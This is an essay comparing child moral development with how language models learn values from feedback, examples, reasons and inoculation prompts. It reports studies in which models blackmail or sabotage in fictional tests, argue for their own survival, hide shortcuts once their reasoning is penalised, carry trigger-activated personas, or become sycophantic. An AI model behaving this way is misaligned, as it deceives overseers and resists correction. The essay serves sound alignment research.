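Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures could change, but the decline is steady and large. Pooling makes the models more alike but not neutral, because both copies move toward whatever most of the pooled raters prefer.

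A model can also learn to give different users different answers. When the training examples stated each user's party, Mistral later answered Democrats and Republicans differently on about 19% to 24% of questions, while Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%. Mistral had drifted least in the main experiment and Qwen most, so a model that drifts little toward its audience's views might still tell each user what they want to hear. However, each model had only one run.

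Some commercial assistants already tailor their answers in this way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. The users revealed this identity in small talk, then asked about subjects such as abortion. Grok adapted to users even on gun control, on which they had expressed no view. Claude refused to give most users an opinion and engaged more with conservatives, though without moving toward their views. The audit doesn't show whether user feedback caused any of this.

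### A simulated market

The fine-tuning experiments cover one round of feedback. To study many rounds, Törnberg and colleagues used a simulation with no language models in it. Each of 5,000 users has a fixed political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and repeatedly chooses among four models, favoring those close to it. A model's position z then moves toward f, the average feedback from its audience:

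next z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback and λ is a pull back toward the center. Törnberg and colleagues based the range for η on their fine-tuning results, and they based the users' sensitivity to politics on the earlier experiment with people. In their main simulation, small initial differences between the models grew, because a model slightly to the left attracted left-leaning users, whose feedback moved it further left. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, the differences largely disappeared.

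The equation also limits how far a model can go. If its audience stays the same, the model settles at

z = ηf / (η + λ)

For an audience that is 90% left-wing or 90% right-wing, f is 0.32 from the center. The model ends up about 0.27 from the center with the main settings (η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01), and 0.16 with a stronger pull of λ = 0.05. It never becomes more extreme than its audience. The users' opinions are fixed, so the simulation can't show whether a partisan model would make its users more partisan.

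The differences grew only when users cared enough about politics and the pull to the center was weak enough. The main simulation assumed that users' sensitivity was near the top of the range that the human data allow. Nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences between the fine-tuned copies or choose a model because of them. Experiments provide evidence that one-sided feedback moves a model, but the self-reinforcing spiral has appeared only in the simulation.

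### Polite customers

Törnberg and colleagues' simulated users always reported their preferences accurately, but real people often thank someone just for trying. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how such politeness affects a small model that keeps learning while it works. Over 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year each, Qwen3 models attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most lives took place in a simulated online shop, where the model's score, from 0 to 100, depended on how well its purchases matched customers' requests.

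When the judge knew the true score, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Five models that also considered users' comments when judging themselves peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate model do the judging from only the request and the user's reaction. One simulated shopper wanted loafers, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge took this as the highest praise, so the assistant trained on its failure. Three of the five lives trained on one to three such failures on the first night, scored between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

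An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. For two weeks, four of five lives did almost as well as those with the true score. But the judge accepted only about two lessons a day. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though nearly all their lessons were sound, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

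Across 97 lives, final scores tended to be lower when failed attempts made up a larger share of the lessons in the first two weeks (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer comparison because every life starts at about the same level. Of the 20 lives whose judge read users' reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted any lessons.

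These experiments measure competence, so they aren't direct evidence about values. A model that "collapsed" had stopped buying things, and the successful ones had mainly learned to complete a purchase. But the same problem could arise with values, because users can only react to what they can see. Kongsilp also tested the improved judge in a simulated customer service job, where customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking correctly. They sincerely thanked it even when it had failed, and these failures made up 80% of the examples it learned from. The larger of the two models fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%, though it also fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes.

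A moral flaw in an answer can be even harder to notice than a mistake in a booking. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with their sister may be grateful for a one-sided answer, because they haven't heard her side either. Unlike the online shop, the conversation has no score to reveal the mistake later.

### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a method that uses the user's next message as a hint, so no judge has to decide which answers were good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts a work email with "Hey" 30% of the time, and the user asks for a more formal version. With that request as a hint, the probability falls to 2%. The signal is log(0.02/0.30), or about −2.7, so training makes "Hey" less likely in future emails.

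If the user instead asks "What is 27*4?", the hint has almost nothing to do with the email. The probability might be 29%, which gives a signal of about −0.03, so the model barely changes. The method can therefore handle irrelevant replies without a filter. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on randomly chosen conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 2.6 when they selected conversations that contained feedback. It did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding questions.

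Hostile replies, by contrast, are often highly relevant. Suppose a model begins an answer with a safety warning 60% of the time, the user replies "stop lecturing me", and the probability falls to 10% with that hint. The signal is −1.8, whether the warning was needless or could have saved the user's life. Because the prompt instructs the model to use the user's message as a guide, the signal measures how much the message would change the answer, not whether it should. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback. There is some protection if the model would repeat the warning despite the complaint, because it then receives almost no signal. They also suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt.

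Models can learn quickly from these signals. After 200 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a small model's summaries beat those of its original version more than 95% of the time. When another test reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Such fast learning makes mistakes easier to correct, but it could also make good habits easy to undo. The experiments covered writing style, so they don't show whether a model would lose a moral norm as quickly.

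*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to limit what a model learns from a single message. The system splits the message into parts and compares each part with the original request. If the user corrects a fact, the system trains the correction into the model's default behavior. If the user asks for a cooking analogy, a second component learns when to add things like that. If the user suddenly asks for a poem, the system learns nothing from that part. The training also penalizes changes to the model's original probabilities. If this penalty had the same weight as the user's feedback, the probability of "Hey" would fall from 30% to about 9% instead of 2%.

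This sorting could stop some hostile messages, such as those that conflict with the task. But the system sorts messages by what they ask for and doesn't track whether the user is trustworthy, so a false correction could get through if the model accepted it as true.

### Helpers and trolls

Meta worked on the problem of untrustworthy users several years earlier, when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. Meta planned to filter the data by user, then retrain the model in large batches instead of continuously.

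To develop such a filter, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a classifier on simulated users' labels to recognize unsafe messages. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled messages correctly, and half were "trolls", most of whom gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers repeatedly trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with users' labels on the rest. They could then discard individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, discard all the labels from users who disagreed too often, or do both. The table shows the final classifier's error rates. With helpers alone, the error rate was 4%.

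| Screening | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad labels | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helps because trolls tend to give bad feedback repeatedly. But relying only on removing users also discards correct feedback, since even these trolls were right a fifth of the time. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognize, and labelled them all safe. Screening made the results worse with these trolls, perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind for comparison.

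The method effectively treats agreement with other users as a sign of honesty. In the test with ordinary trolls, about 40% of the labels were wrong, so agreeing with the majority was still a good sign of honesty. If most labels had been wrong, the honest users would have looked like trolls.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, tried the filter on real ratings of BlenderBot 3. About 30% of participants had tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages, but filtering out suspicious users only raised a model's accuracy at predicting whether a reply was good from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on about a quarter as many ratings from paid annotators gave 88.8%. That comparison favors the paid annotators somewhat, because annotators also labeled the test examples.

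The filter may have helped so little because many hostile users gave honest ratings. In hostile conversations, annotators approved of 77% of the chatbot's unrated messages, 81% of those the user had liked, and 36% of those the user had marked as off topic. In ordinary conversations the figures were 85%, 92% and 39%. Hostile users' likes were less informative than ordinary users' likes, but their reports that a message was off topic were almost as reliable. A developer who ignored all feedback from hostile users would lose many useful corrections.

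Many users give no ratings. Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users ever gave any, and their tastes may differ from everyone else's. Developers can also learn from clicks, copied text and skipped answers, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that some answers are more likely to get a reaction than others, whatever their quality. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may have had no need to copy it.

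### Discounting a distrusted critic

A child can ignore criticism from a known liar. The preschoolers in the naming experiments believed the speaker who had been right before. They could do this because they knew who was speaking and could check each speaker's answers against the names they already knew for familiar objects. In ordinary training on ratings, a thumbs up counts the same whoever gives it. A model might recognize during a conversation that a user is trying to manipulate it, but this doesn't change how the user's rating counts in training unless developers design the training to do so.

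One way to build in distrust is to record who gave each rating. The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust value α for each rater at the same time as it learns a reward R for each option. It takes the probability that a rater prefers A to B to be

1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(A) − R(B))))

Raters with a positive α count in the normal way, and those with an α near zero hardly count. If α is negative, the method reverses the rater's preferences, so even a consistent liar provides useful information. However, changing the sign of every α and every R leaves all the probabilities the same. The ratings therefore fit equally well whether most raters are honest or most are lying, and choosing between these interpretations requires some basis other than the ratings.

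*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves more generally that if hostile raters are in the majority in some contexts, no way of combining the ratings can reliably recover the truth. The learner needs outside audits, meaning checks that don't depend on the raters, and the paper proves that these are enough. The learner also has to judge how far to trust each rater separately in each context, since a rater may be honest about recipes and dishonest about a rival's products.

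The checks themselves can be imperfect. In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters lose influence if their ratings are further from a reference value than honest ratings are. Suppose both the reference and honest raters miss the truth by σ on average. A dishonest rater with an average bias of δ will be at least δ − σ from the reference. To keep their influence they must stay within σ of it, so

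δ − σ ≤ σ, and therefore δ ≤ 2σ

The paper treats a bias this small as effectively harmless, which may be too optimistic for a language model. If σ is 0.1, the bias can be as large as 0.2. If enough raters share it to shift the reward by 0.2, a β of 0.05 would multiply the favored answer's relative weight by exp(4), or about 55.

To discount bad critics as a child can, a training system would therefore have to track each rater's reliability on each kind of question and check a sample of answers independently. The case of Kongsilp's customers suggests that it should also record what raters could see, because even an honest rater can be wrong about a hidden result. Developers can check a purchase against the request or a booking against a database, but they have no comparable check for a contested political question. An audit would only compare the raters' views with views that someone had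 chosen as the standard. Pooling the ratings doesn't avoid this choice because, as Törnberg and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide which groups the pool represents and when to protect a minority's claims against the majority's preferences.

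## Do explanations shape values better than rewards and penalties?

A model can learn from a rating which answer someone preferred, but not why. Parents face a similar choice when a child hits a friend in a fight over a toy. They can punish the child, or they can explain that the friend is crying because being hit hurts, an approach psychologists call induction. The idea that reasons work better than force is much older than psychology. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui* (Liu and Liu, 2026) analyzes a Qing-era Chinese primer, which warns that people who submit to power do not assent in their hearts. Many of the primer's rules for children still come without a reason.

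If models resemble children in this respect, norms taught with reasons should carry over to new situations better than norms taught by reward and penalty.

### Empathy, guilt and acceptance

The best-known theory of induction comes from the American psychologist Martin Hoffman. *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* (Maggi, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2022) describes the two techniques he compared it with. A parent who uses power assertion hits, threatens or takes away privileges, and one who uses love withdrawal turns cold until the child behaves. Both make children worry about themselves, whereas induction turns their attention to the victim. Children feel some of the victim's distress through empathy, and once they understand that they caused it, the distress becomes guilt. The next time they are tempted, they may remember the victim and feel guilty in advance,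 even if no parent is there. Hoffman thought parents still needed some pressure to get a child to stop and listen, but a child who is very frightened or angry won't take much in.

Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, argued that internalization depends on more than the parent's choice of technique. In their model, a child has to perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. Acceptance is more likely if the parent's actions seem appropriate, if the child is motivated to agree, and if the value feels self-generated. An explanation can therefore fail because it was too long to follow, or because the child understood it but thought the matter was none of the parent's business. Maggi and colleagues report that children accept criticism more easily when they have hurt someone than when a parent objects to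 their clothes or friends. In Grusec and Goodnow's model, a punishment can also teach a value if the child understands what it was for and considers it fair.

Grazyna Kochanska's distinction between committed compliance and situational compliance, which depends on reminders, helps researchers look for internalization at an earlier stage. In 2001, Kochanska, Coy and Murray reported on 108 children observed several times between 14 and 45 months of age. The children found it much easier to leave attractive toys alone than to keep tidying up. Those who showed more committed compliance with their mothers also followed the rules more when they were alone. Situational compliance had no such link.

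Most of the evidence for induction is correlational. Parents who explain more have children who show more guilt and do more to repair the harm they cause. In a 2003 study by Kochanska that Maggi and colleagues describe, mothers' power assertion when their children were 14 to 45 months old explained an additional 15% of the variation in the children's antisocial conduct at 73 months. As with pre-arming, these correlations may arise because parents are responding to their children's behavior, or because parents and children share genes. The effect of discipline may also depend on temperament, since in Kochanska's work gentle discipline seemed to help fearful children develop a conscience more than it helped fearless ones.

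Some experiments have tested giving reasons. In 1969, Ross Parke played a loud noise when boys reached for certain toys. Boys who were also told that the toys might break touched them less when left alone. This supports giving reasons, though the reason was about damage to property rather than harm to a person. Experiments with penalties are more common. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* pooled 19 randomized experiments on four techniques, which did not include induction. Time-outs for disobedience raised observed compliance by 1.72 standard deviations and briefly ignoring the child raised it by 0.36, while praise had no reliable effect. Nearly all the experiments lasted a single session and measured whether children did as they were told. They are good evidence that penalties produce compliance, but they don't show what the children would have done alone.

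### The forbidden toy

A set of experiments tested children alone after threats of different strengths. In one of them, in 1963, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith forbade nursery school children to play with a toy they liked. The children obeyed whether the threat was mild or severe, but 8 of 22 liked the toy less than before after a mild threat, and none did after a severe one.

Jonathan Freedman showed in 1965 that the difference could last. He told boys aged about seven to ten not to play with a battery-powered robot. Some heard that he would be very angry if they did, and others only that it was wrong. He then left the room, and almost none of the boys touched it. About six weeks later, a different experimenter left them with the same toys and said nothing about the rule. Fourteen of the 21 boys who had heard the severe threat played with the robot, compared with 6 of the 21 who had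 heard the mild one. The mild threat had no such advantage in other groups, where Freedman had stayed in the room during the first session, apparently because his presence was enough to explain why the boys had left the robot alone.

The psychologist Mark Lepper later called this the minimal-sufficiency principle. Pressure that is just sufficient to make children comply leaves them looking for another reason for what they did, such as not wanting the toy or being a good child. Strong pressure already explains it. Bem's self-perception theory makes the reasoning easy to write down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of boys don't care about the robot and would obey anyway. If a severe threat makes every keen boy obey too, obedience reveals nothing, and the chance that an obedient boy doesn't care stays at 30%. If a mild threat stops only 40% of the keen boys, the chance becomes

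0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.52

So a boy who has resisted after a mild threat has better grounds for concluding that he never much wanted the robot.

Rewards can have a similar effect. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some preschoolers a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which they already enjoyed. One to two weeks later, these children spent 8.6% of their free time drawing. Children who got no certificate spent 16.7%, and those who got one as a surprise, and so couldn't have been drawing to earn it, spent 18.1%.

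All these groups were small, and leaving a robot alone is not the same as having a moral value. The theory behind the toy experiments is also in doubt. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a related experiment in which adults wrote essays against their own views, and those who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes no more than those who didn't. This doesn't refute Freedman's result, since the boys in his study were resisting temptation, not writing essays, but it makes a replication with children more desirable.

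### Training on the reasons

AI developers have begun to favor explanation over lists of rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, a document it uses to train its Claude models, replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to train models on why the principles matter. Both companies are relying on something like induction, but their documents only describe what they hope it will do. Experiments are needed to test whether it works.

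*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports one of the most direct tests. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant had behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. For another set of transcripts, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the answers to think about its ethics, then removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant behaved well and discussed why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

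Training on quite different material also reduced misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior to around 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens in which the assistant itself faced the dilemma. Training on advice also improved the model's conduct more in a broader audit.

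Induction predicts this pattern, but reasons weren't the only thing that changed. In a final step, Claude had improved the answers in the advice set using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. The rewrite may have added better reasons, better advice or both. Separating the two effects would require equally careful answers without the reasons.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to doing this, using small models and simpler habits. They trained a model on mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer also contained the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure was 94.5%. That looks like a triumph for explanation until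 one reads the sentence again. It states a rule and gives no reason for it. A sentence that had nothing to do with boxes, saying that the question came from a larger set, raised the figure to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this. Other filler sentences worked less well, so the content of the rule did matter, but some of the benefit evidently came from something else.

Their other two experiments used real reasons. Models trained on advice that explained why animal suffering matters showed more concern for animals in new conversations than models trained on similar advice with ordinary practical reasons. Models trained to argue for their own survival did so most strongly when the training answers explained what a shutdown would destroy. The second result shows that explanations can spread bad values as well as good ones. Hoffman's theory wouldn't predict this result, since there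 is no victim to feel for, but Grusec and Goodnow's would allow it.

De la Fuente and Conmy also varied who wrote the reasons, which bears on Grusec and Goodnow's suggestion that children accept a value more easily if it feels self-generated. When the small model rewrote the training answers itself, it kept more of its general ability but picked up the trait less strongly than when GPT-4.1 rewrote them. This is a weak test, since GPT-4.1 may have written more forceful reasons, but it gives no sign that a model picks up a trait more strongly from reasons it wrote itself.

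### Knowing the charter

A developer can also teach principles through documents before giving examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of the desired values, then on example answers, and compared the result with training on the answers alone. One specification was a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make a model less concerned with its own survival. The documents affected what models learned from examples that fitted more than one motive, and helped with behavior that the examples didn't cover.

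In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how much such documents could withstand. They invented a world in which an AI sends out trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules. They then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers and then on the same examples, chose profit 92% of the time. So the documents determined which motive each model learned from the same examples.

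Having 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favor profit over the charter was enough to undo this, and the charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It retained the rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before. In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, it had perceived the message accurately, and its words suggested acceptance, but its choices didn't.

Other results support the same conclusion. The charter had seven rules, and in one experiment the examples demonstrated only five. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. A smaller model followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. The gains shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. In another experiment, the researchers used reward instead of example answers. A version that reasoned in writing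 sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the more profitable crew anyway.

Kutasov and colleagues found a milder gap in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. The models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. Similarly, a child who can say what the family believes but gives a different answer about themselves has not fully internalized those beliefs. The training did still change conduct, as a large set of such documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

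OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less success with Tice and colleagues' stories about AI, which include the AI's reasons. The researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned stories. They then trained it on mathematics and coding, without any safety training. The stories had the expected effect on multiple-choice dilemmas like those in the stories, but the two versions of the model didn't differ consistently in realistic conversations and tasks. Both did better than a model trained without the stories in some of the conversation tests, perhaps because even the misaligned stories had made alignment a more familiar subject.

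Reward can generalize better than the theory suggests. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They did not first train it on documents about these traits, and they added only a small amount of this trait training to the usual training. The model did better than an otherwise similar model without the trait training on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating on tasks. Even when all the trait training was about health, the model improved on unrelated subjects.

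This counts against the idea that reward can only teach a narrow habit. It doesn't show that reward works better than reasons, because that study had no model trained on reasons for comparison. The reward may also have taught some reasoning, since one of the traits was the ability to explain one's thinking. The variety of the situations and the breadth of the traits probably matter too. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that more varied training environments helped, even though the added variety was mostly longer instructions and tools the model never needed.

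There is therefore decent evidence for adding reasons to good examples, but much weaker evidence for using reasons instead of examples. A fairer test of induction than any of these would teach the same conduct in the same situations, once through reasons and once through reward.

### Asking for the bad behavior

According to minimal sufficiency theory, strong outside pressure can stop a child from internalizing good behavior. Perhaps it could also stop a model from internalizing bad behavior. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that seems to do this. The researchers train a model on examples of bad behavior together with an instruction to behave that way, then test the model without the instruction.

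In their simplest example, which did not involve morals, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily it would learn both habits, but when every training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. They then studied emergent misalignment, using insecure code among other things. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost entirely prevented the broad misbehavior, though the model still learned to write insecure code. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic's own training, where cheating on tasks caused broad misalignment and this kind of prompt reduced it by 75–90%.

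The instruction seems to work as Freedman's severe threat did, but with a useful result. It explains the bad act, so the act is weaker evidence of the model's character. Tan and colleagues describe the instruction as "explaining away" the malice that a model would otherwise detect in the data. The instruction's content mattered in their tests. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented broad misalignment, while a similarly worded placebo that did not mention errors failed to.

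There is a simpler account that leaves character out. Training raises an answer's probability p by raising its score z inside the model, and the strength of the push is

d(log p) / dz = 1 − p

If the model would give a bad answer 5% of the time, the push is 0.95. If an instruction raises that to 90%, the push is 0.10. The model has little left to learn, so training changes it less. This also fits a finding from a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025), that instructions tend to work better when they elicit the bad behavior more strongly before training.

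Tan and colleagues tested this with invented associations. They taught a model that it answers in capitals when called Alice and in Spanish when called Bob. An instruction that depended on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned that association.

The reverse also seems to hold. Kutasov and colleagues report that misbehavior fell further when they put an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved training answers. On the simple account, the instruction made good answers less likely, which left the model with more to learn. Attribution theorists would recognize this too, since we give people more credit for honesty if someone was pressing them to lie.

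Psychologists would still want to know whether the model takes the instruction as a reason. *Inoculation Adapters* suggests that it doesn't have to for inoculation to work. Riché and colleagues trained a removable set of extra weights to produce the bad trait, attached it during the main training, and then removed it. The model received no instruction or explanation of its situation, but it still picked up less of the bad trait. Across nine tests, the method did at least about as well as inoculation prompts, and it also worked for traits that no prompt could bring out. So an explanation the model can read may be only one way to reduce the push toward the trait. In a comment on *Inoculation Prompting*, a member of that project drops the original idea that the prompt works by making misbehavior count as obedience, and favors an explanation along these lines.

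### A lesson with a condition attached

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, propose that the model may instead fully learn the bad behavior but associate it with the training prompt. The behavior then disappears when the prompt is removed, even though the model has not become any better.

If so, a prompt that has nothing to do with the behavior should sometimes work too. Riché and Warncke repeated seven earlier setups and found that it sometimes does. In one, a fact about the metal bismuth suppressed both of the habits they were training. In another, irrelevant prompts made the habits spread more. They also tried thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so that the model couldn't tie the behavior to one fixed phrase. This often brought the bad trait back, and with insecure code it removed the benefit. They ran each condition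 only once, mostly on weaker models than the originals, and they can't say how much of the effect in the earlier papers comes from the model tying the behavior to a fixed phrase. The placebo in Tan and colleagues' test failed, which suggests that this doesn't explain everything.

In an extreme case, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on data that can lead it to identify as Hitler when a trigger is present. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time in one test. With inoculation, the persona stayed hidden in ordinary use, but the model identified as Hitler almost every time when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. Its misaligned answers rose much less, to 13%, and a second inoculation prompt gave rather different results.

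The condition that triggers a behavior can also be broader than the exact words used in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned to associate bad behavior with an invented word for a quarantined environment. Negating the prompt, or replacing the word with an English synonym, often still triggered the behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the most effective triggers put the model into an internal state similar to the one the training prompt produced. Similarity between the internal states predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did.

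Children, like the models in these findings, can learn behavior that depends on a condition. A boy who leaves the robot alone only while a threat is in force has learned one, and according to minimal sufficiency, severe threats teach exactly that. The effect of irrelevant prompts is harder to explain this way. A remark about bismuth gives a child no excuse, so it shouldn't affect what he concludes about himself. A model may learn the condition simply because the remark was always there. In practice, an inoculated model resembles a well-behaved child who hasn't been tested in the one situation where he would misbehave.

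### Punishing the confession

Penalties can also teach a learner to hide the penalized behavior. Google reported an example in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading the reasoning might therefore have thought the penalty was working. Google gives this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

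In 2011, Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared 84 children aged three and four at two private schools in West Africa. Teachers at one school beat or slapped children even for minor offences, while the other school used milder discipline. Each child had to sit alone with a toy without peeking at it. Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter asked about it, most of the peekers at the harsh school lied, and significantly fewer did at the other school. The children from the harsh school also kept up the lie better when answering further questions.

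The parents had chosen the schools, so the families may have differed in other ways, including how they punished children at home. But the result makes sense, because harsh punishment hadn't stopped the children from peeking, and it gave them a stronger reason to deny it.

The same incentive applies to a model, even without fear and perhaps without any intention to deceive. A penalty that depends on what the model writes makes some sentences less probable, and the sentence that mentions the shortcut is the easiest to drop. The closest parallel would be a parent who punishes children only when they own up. Kelman's distinction is useful here too, because the model complied where Google's penalty applied but its conduct elsewhere did not improve. Penalizing the shortcuts themselves would avoid this particular mistake, but only if the developer could detect them without relying on the model's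 own account.

### Teaching one value at a time

A developer who successfully teaches a model a good value may unintentionally teach it others too. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of three open models on one value at a time. ("Induction" here means instilling a value, not explaining as in Hoffman's theory.) The 15 values included honesty, privacy, humor and, for comparison, deception and violence. For each value, the researchers searched existing preference data for pairs of answers where only one expressed it, and rewarded that answer.

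The models expressed the value more often, but they also expressed related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Positive values made the models safer when users asked for something harmful. However, all 15 values made the models sound more human, validating and sycophantic. This effect is easy to explain for empathy but much harder to explain for privacy. Perhaps answers that express any value tend to be warmer and more personal than answers that express none, so the training rewarded the tone along with the value.

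The labels were also imprecise. Human annotators agreed that the target value was present in about 77% of the answers they checked. For empathy the figure was only 38%, perhaps because annotators expect every chatbot to sound empathetic and no longer notice when one does. A parent who praises a child for honesty can say which part of the answer was honest, whereas training on a preference pair reinforces the whole preferred answer, including any opening compliment.

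## Do the earliest examples leave the deepest mark?

Developers have to decide when to teach a model values, as well as which values to teach and how. Sutherland gave extra weight to influences that start early in life, and many parents believe that a child's first years determine the rest of their life. The matching prediction for a model is that values it encounters early in pretraining last longer than values it encounters late.

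People who say that early experience matters most may mean that a biological window closes, so that after a certain age the same experience no longer has the same effect. They may instead mean that whatever a learner takes in first shapes how it learns everything else. Or they may only mean that someone who starts early gets more practice.

A very simple learner helps to separate these claims. Suppose it keeps an estimate v of how acceptable lying is, and each new example x moves the estimate a little:

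new v = v + η(x − v)

Here η is the learning rate. If η stays at 0.001, an example keeps about 0.005% of its original influence after 10,000 more examples, so the learner mostly reflects recent experience. If η is 1/n for the nth example, v is the average of all the examples so far, so it depends on how many there are of each kind, not on their order. Early examples outweigh late ones only if η falls faster than 1/n, which is roughly what a closing window would mean.

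The rule leaves out order effects because it treats an example the same way whatever the learner already knows. A child who has learned that strangers lie will hear a stranger's promise differently from one who hasn't. But the rule does show that coming first doesn't by itself give an example more influence, so a claim that early examples have the most influence needs a separate explanation.

### Romanian orphanages

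The best experimental evidence on early childhood comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. Charles Nelson, Charles Zeanah, Nathan Fox and their colleagues studied 136 children, aged 6 to 31 months, who lived in Romanian orphanages. They picked half at random to move to foster families, and the rest stayed in the usual care. In 2007 they reported that at four and a half the foster group had an average IQ of 81 and the other group 73. Local children who had never lived in an institution averaged 109.

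Within the foster group, children who moved between 18 and 24 months averaged about 87, and those who moved after 30 months averaged about 72. The gap may reflect a window that closes at around the age of two, but the researchers randomly assigned only foster care, not the age at which a child moved, and children who moved later had also spent longer in the orphanage.

A 2015 study by Humphreys and colleagues measured something closer to a value than IQ. When the children were about 12, it assessed their callous-unemotional traits, such as feeling little guilt or not caring about other people's feelings. Boys in the foster group scored lower than boys in the other group, but girls showed no such difference. So early care probably affects something like a conscience, at least in boys. However, the experiment compared good care with poor care, not early care with late care.

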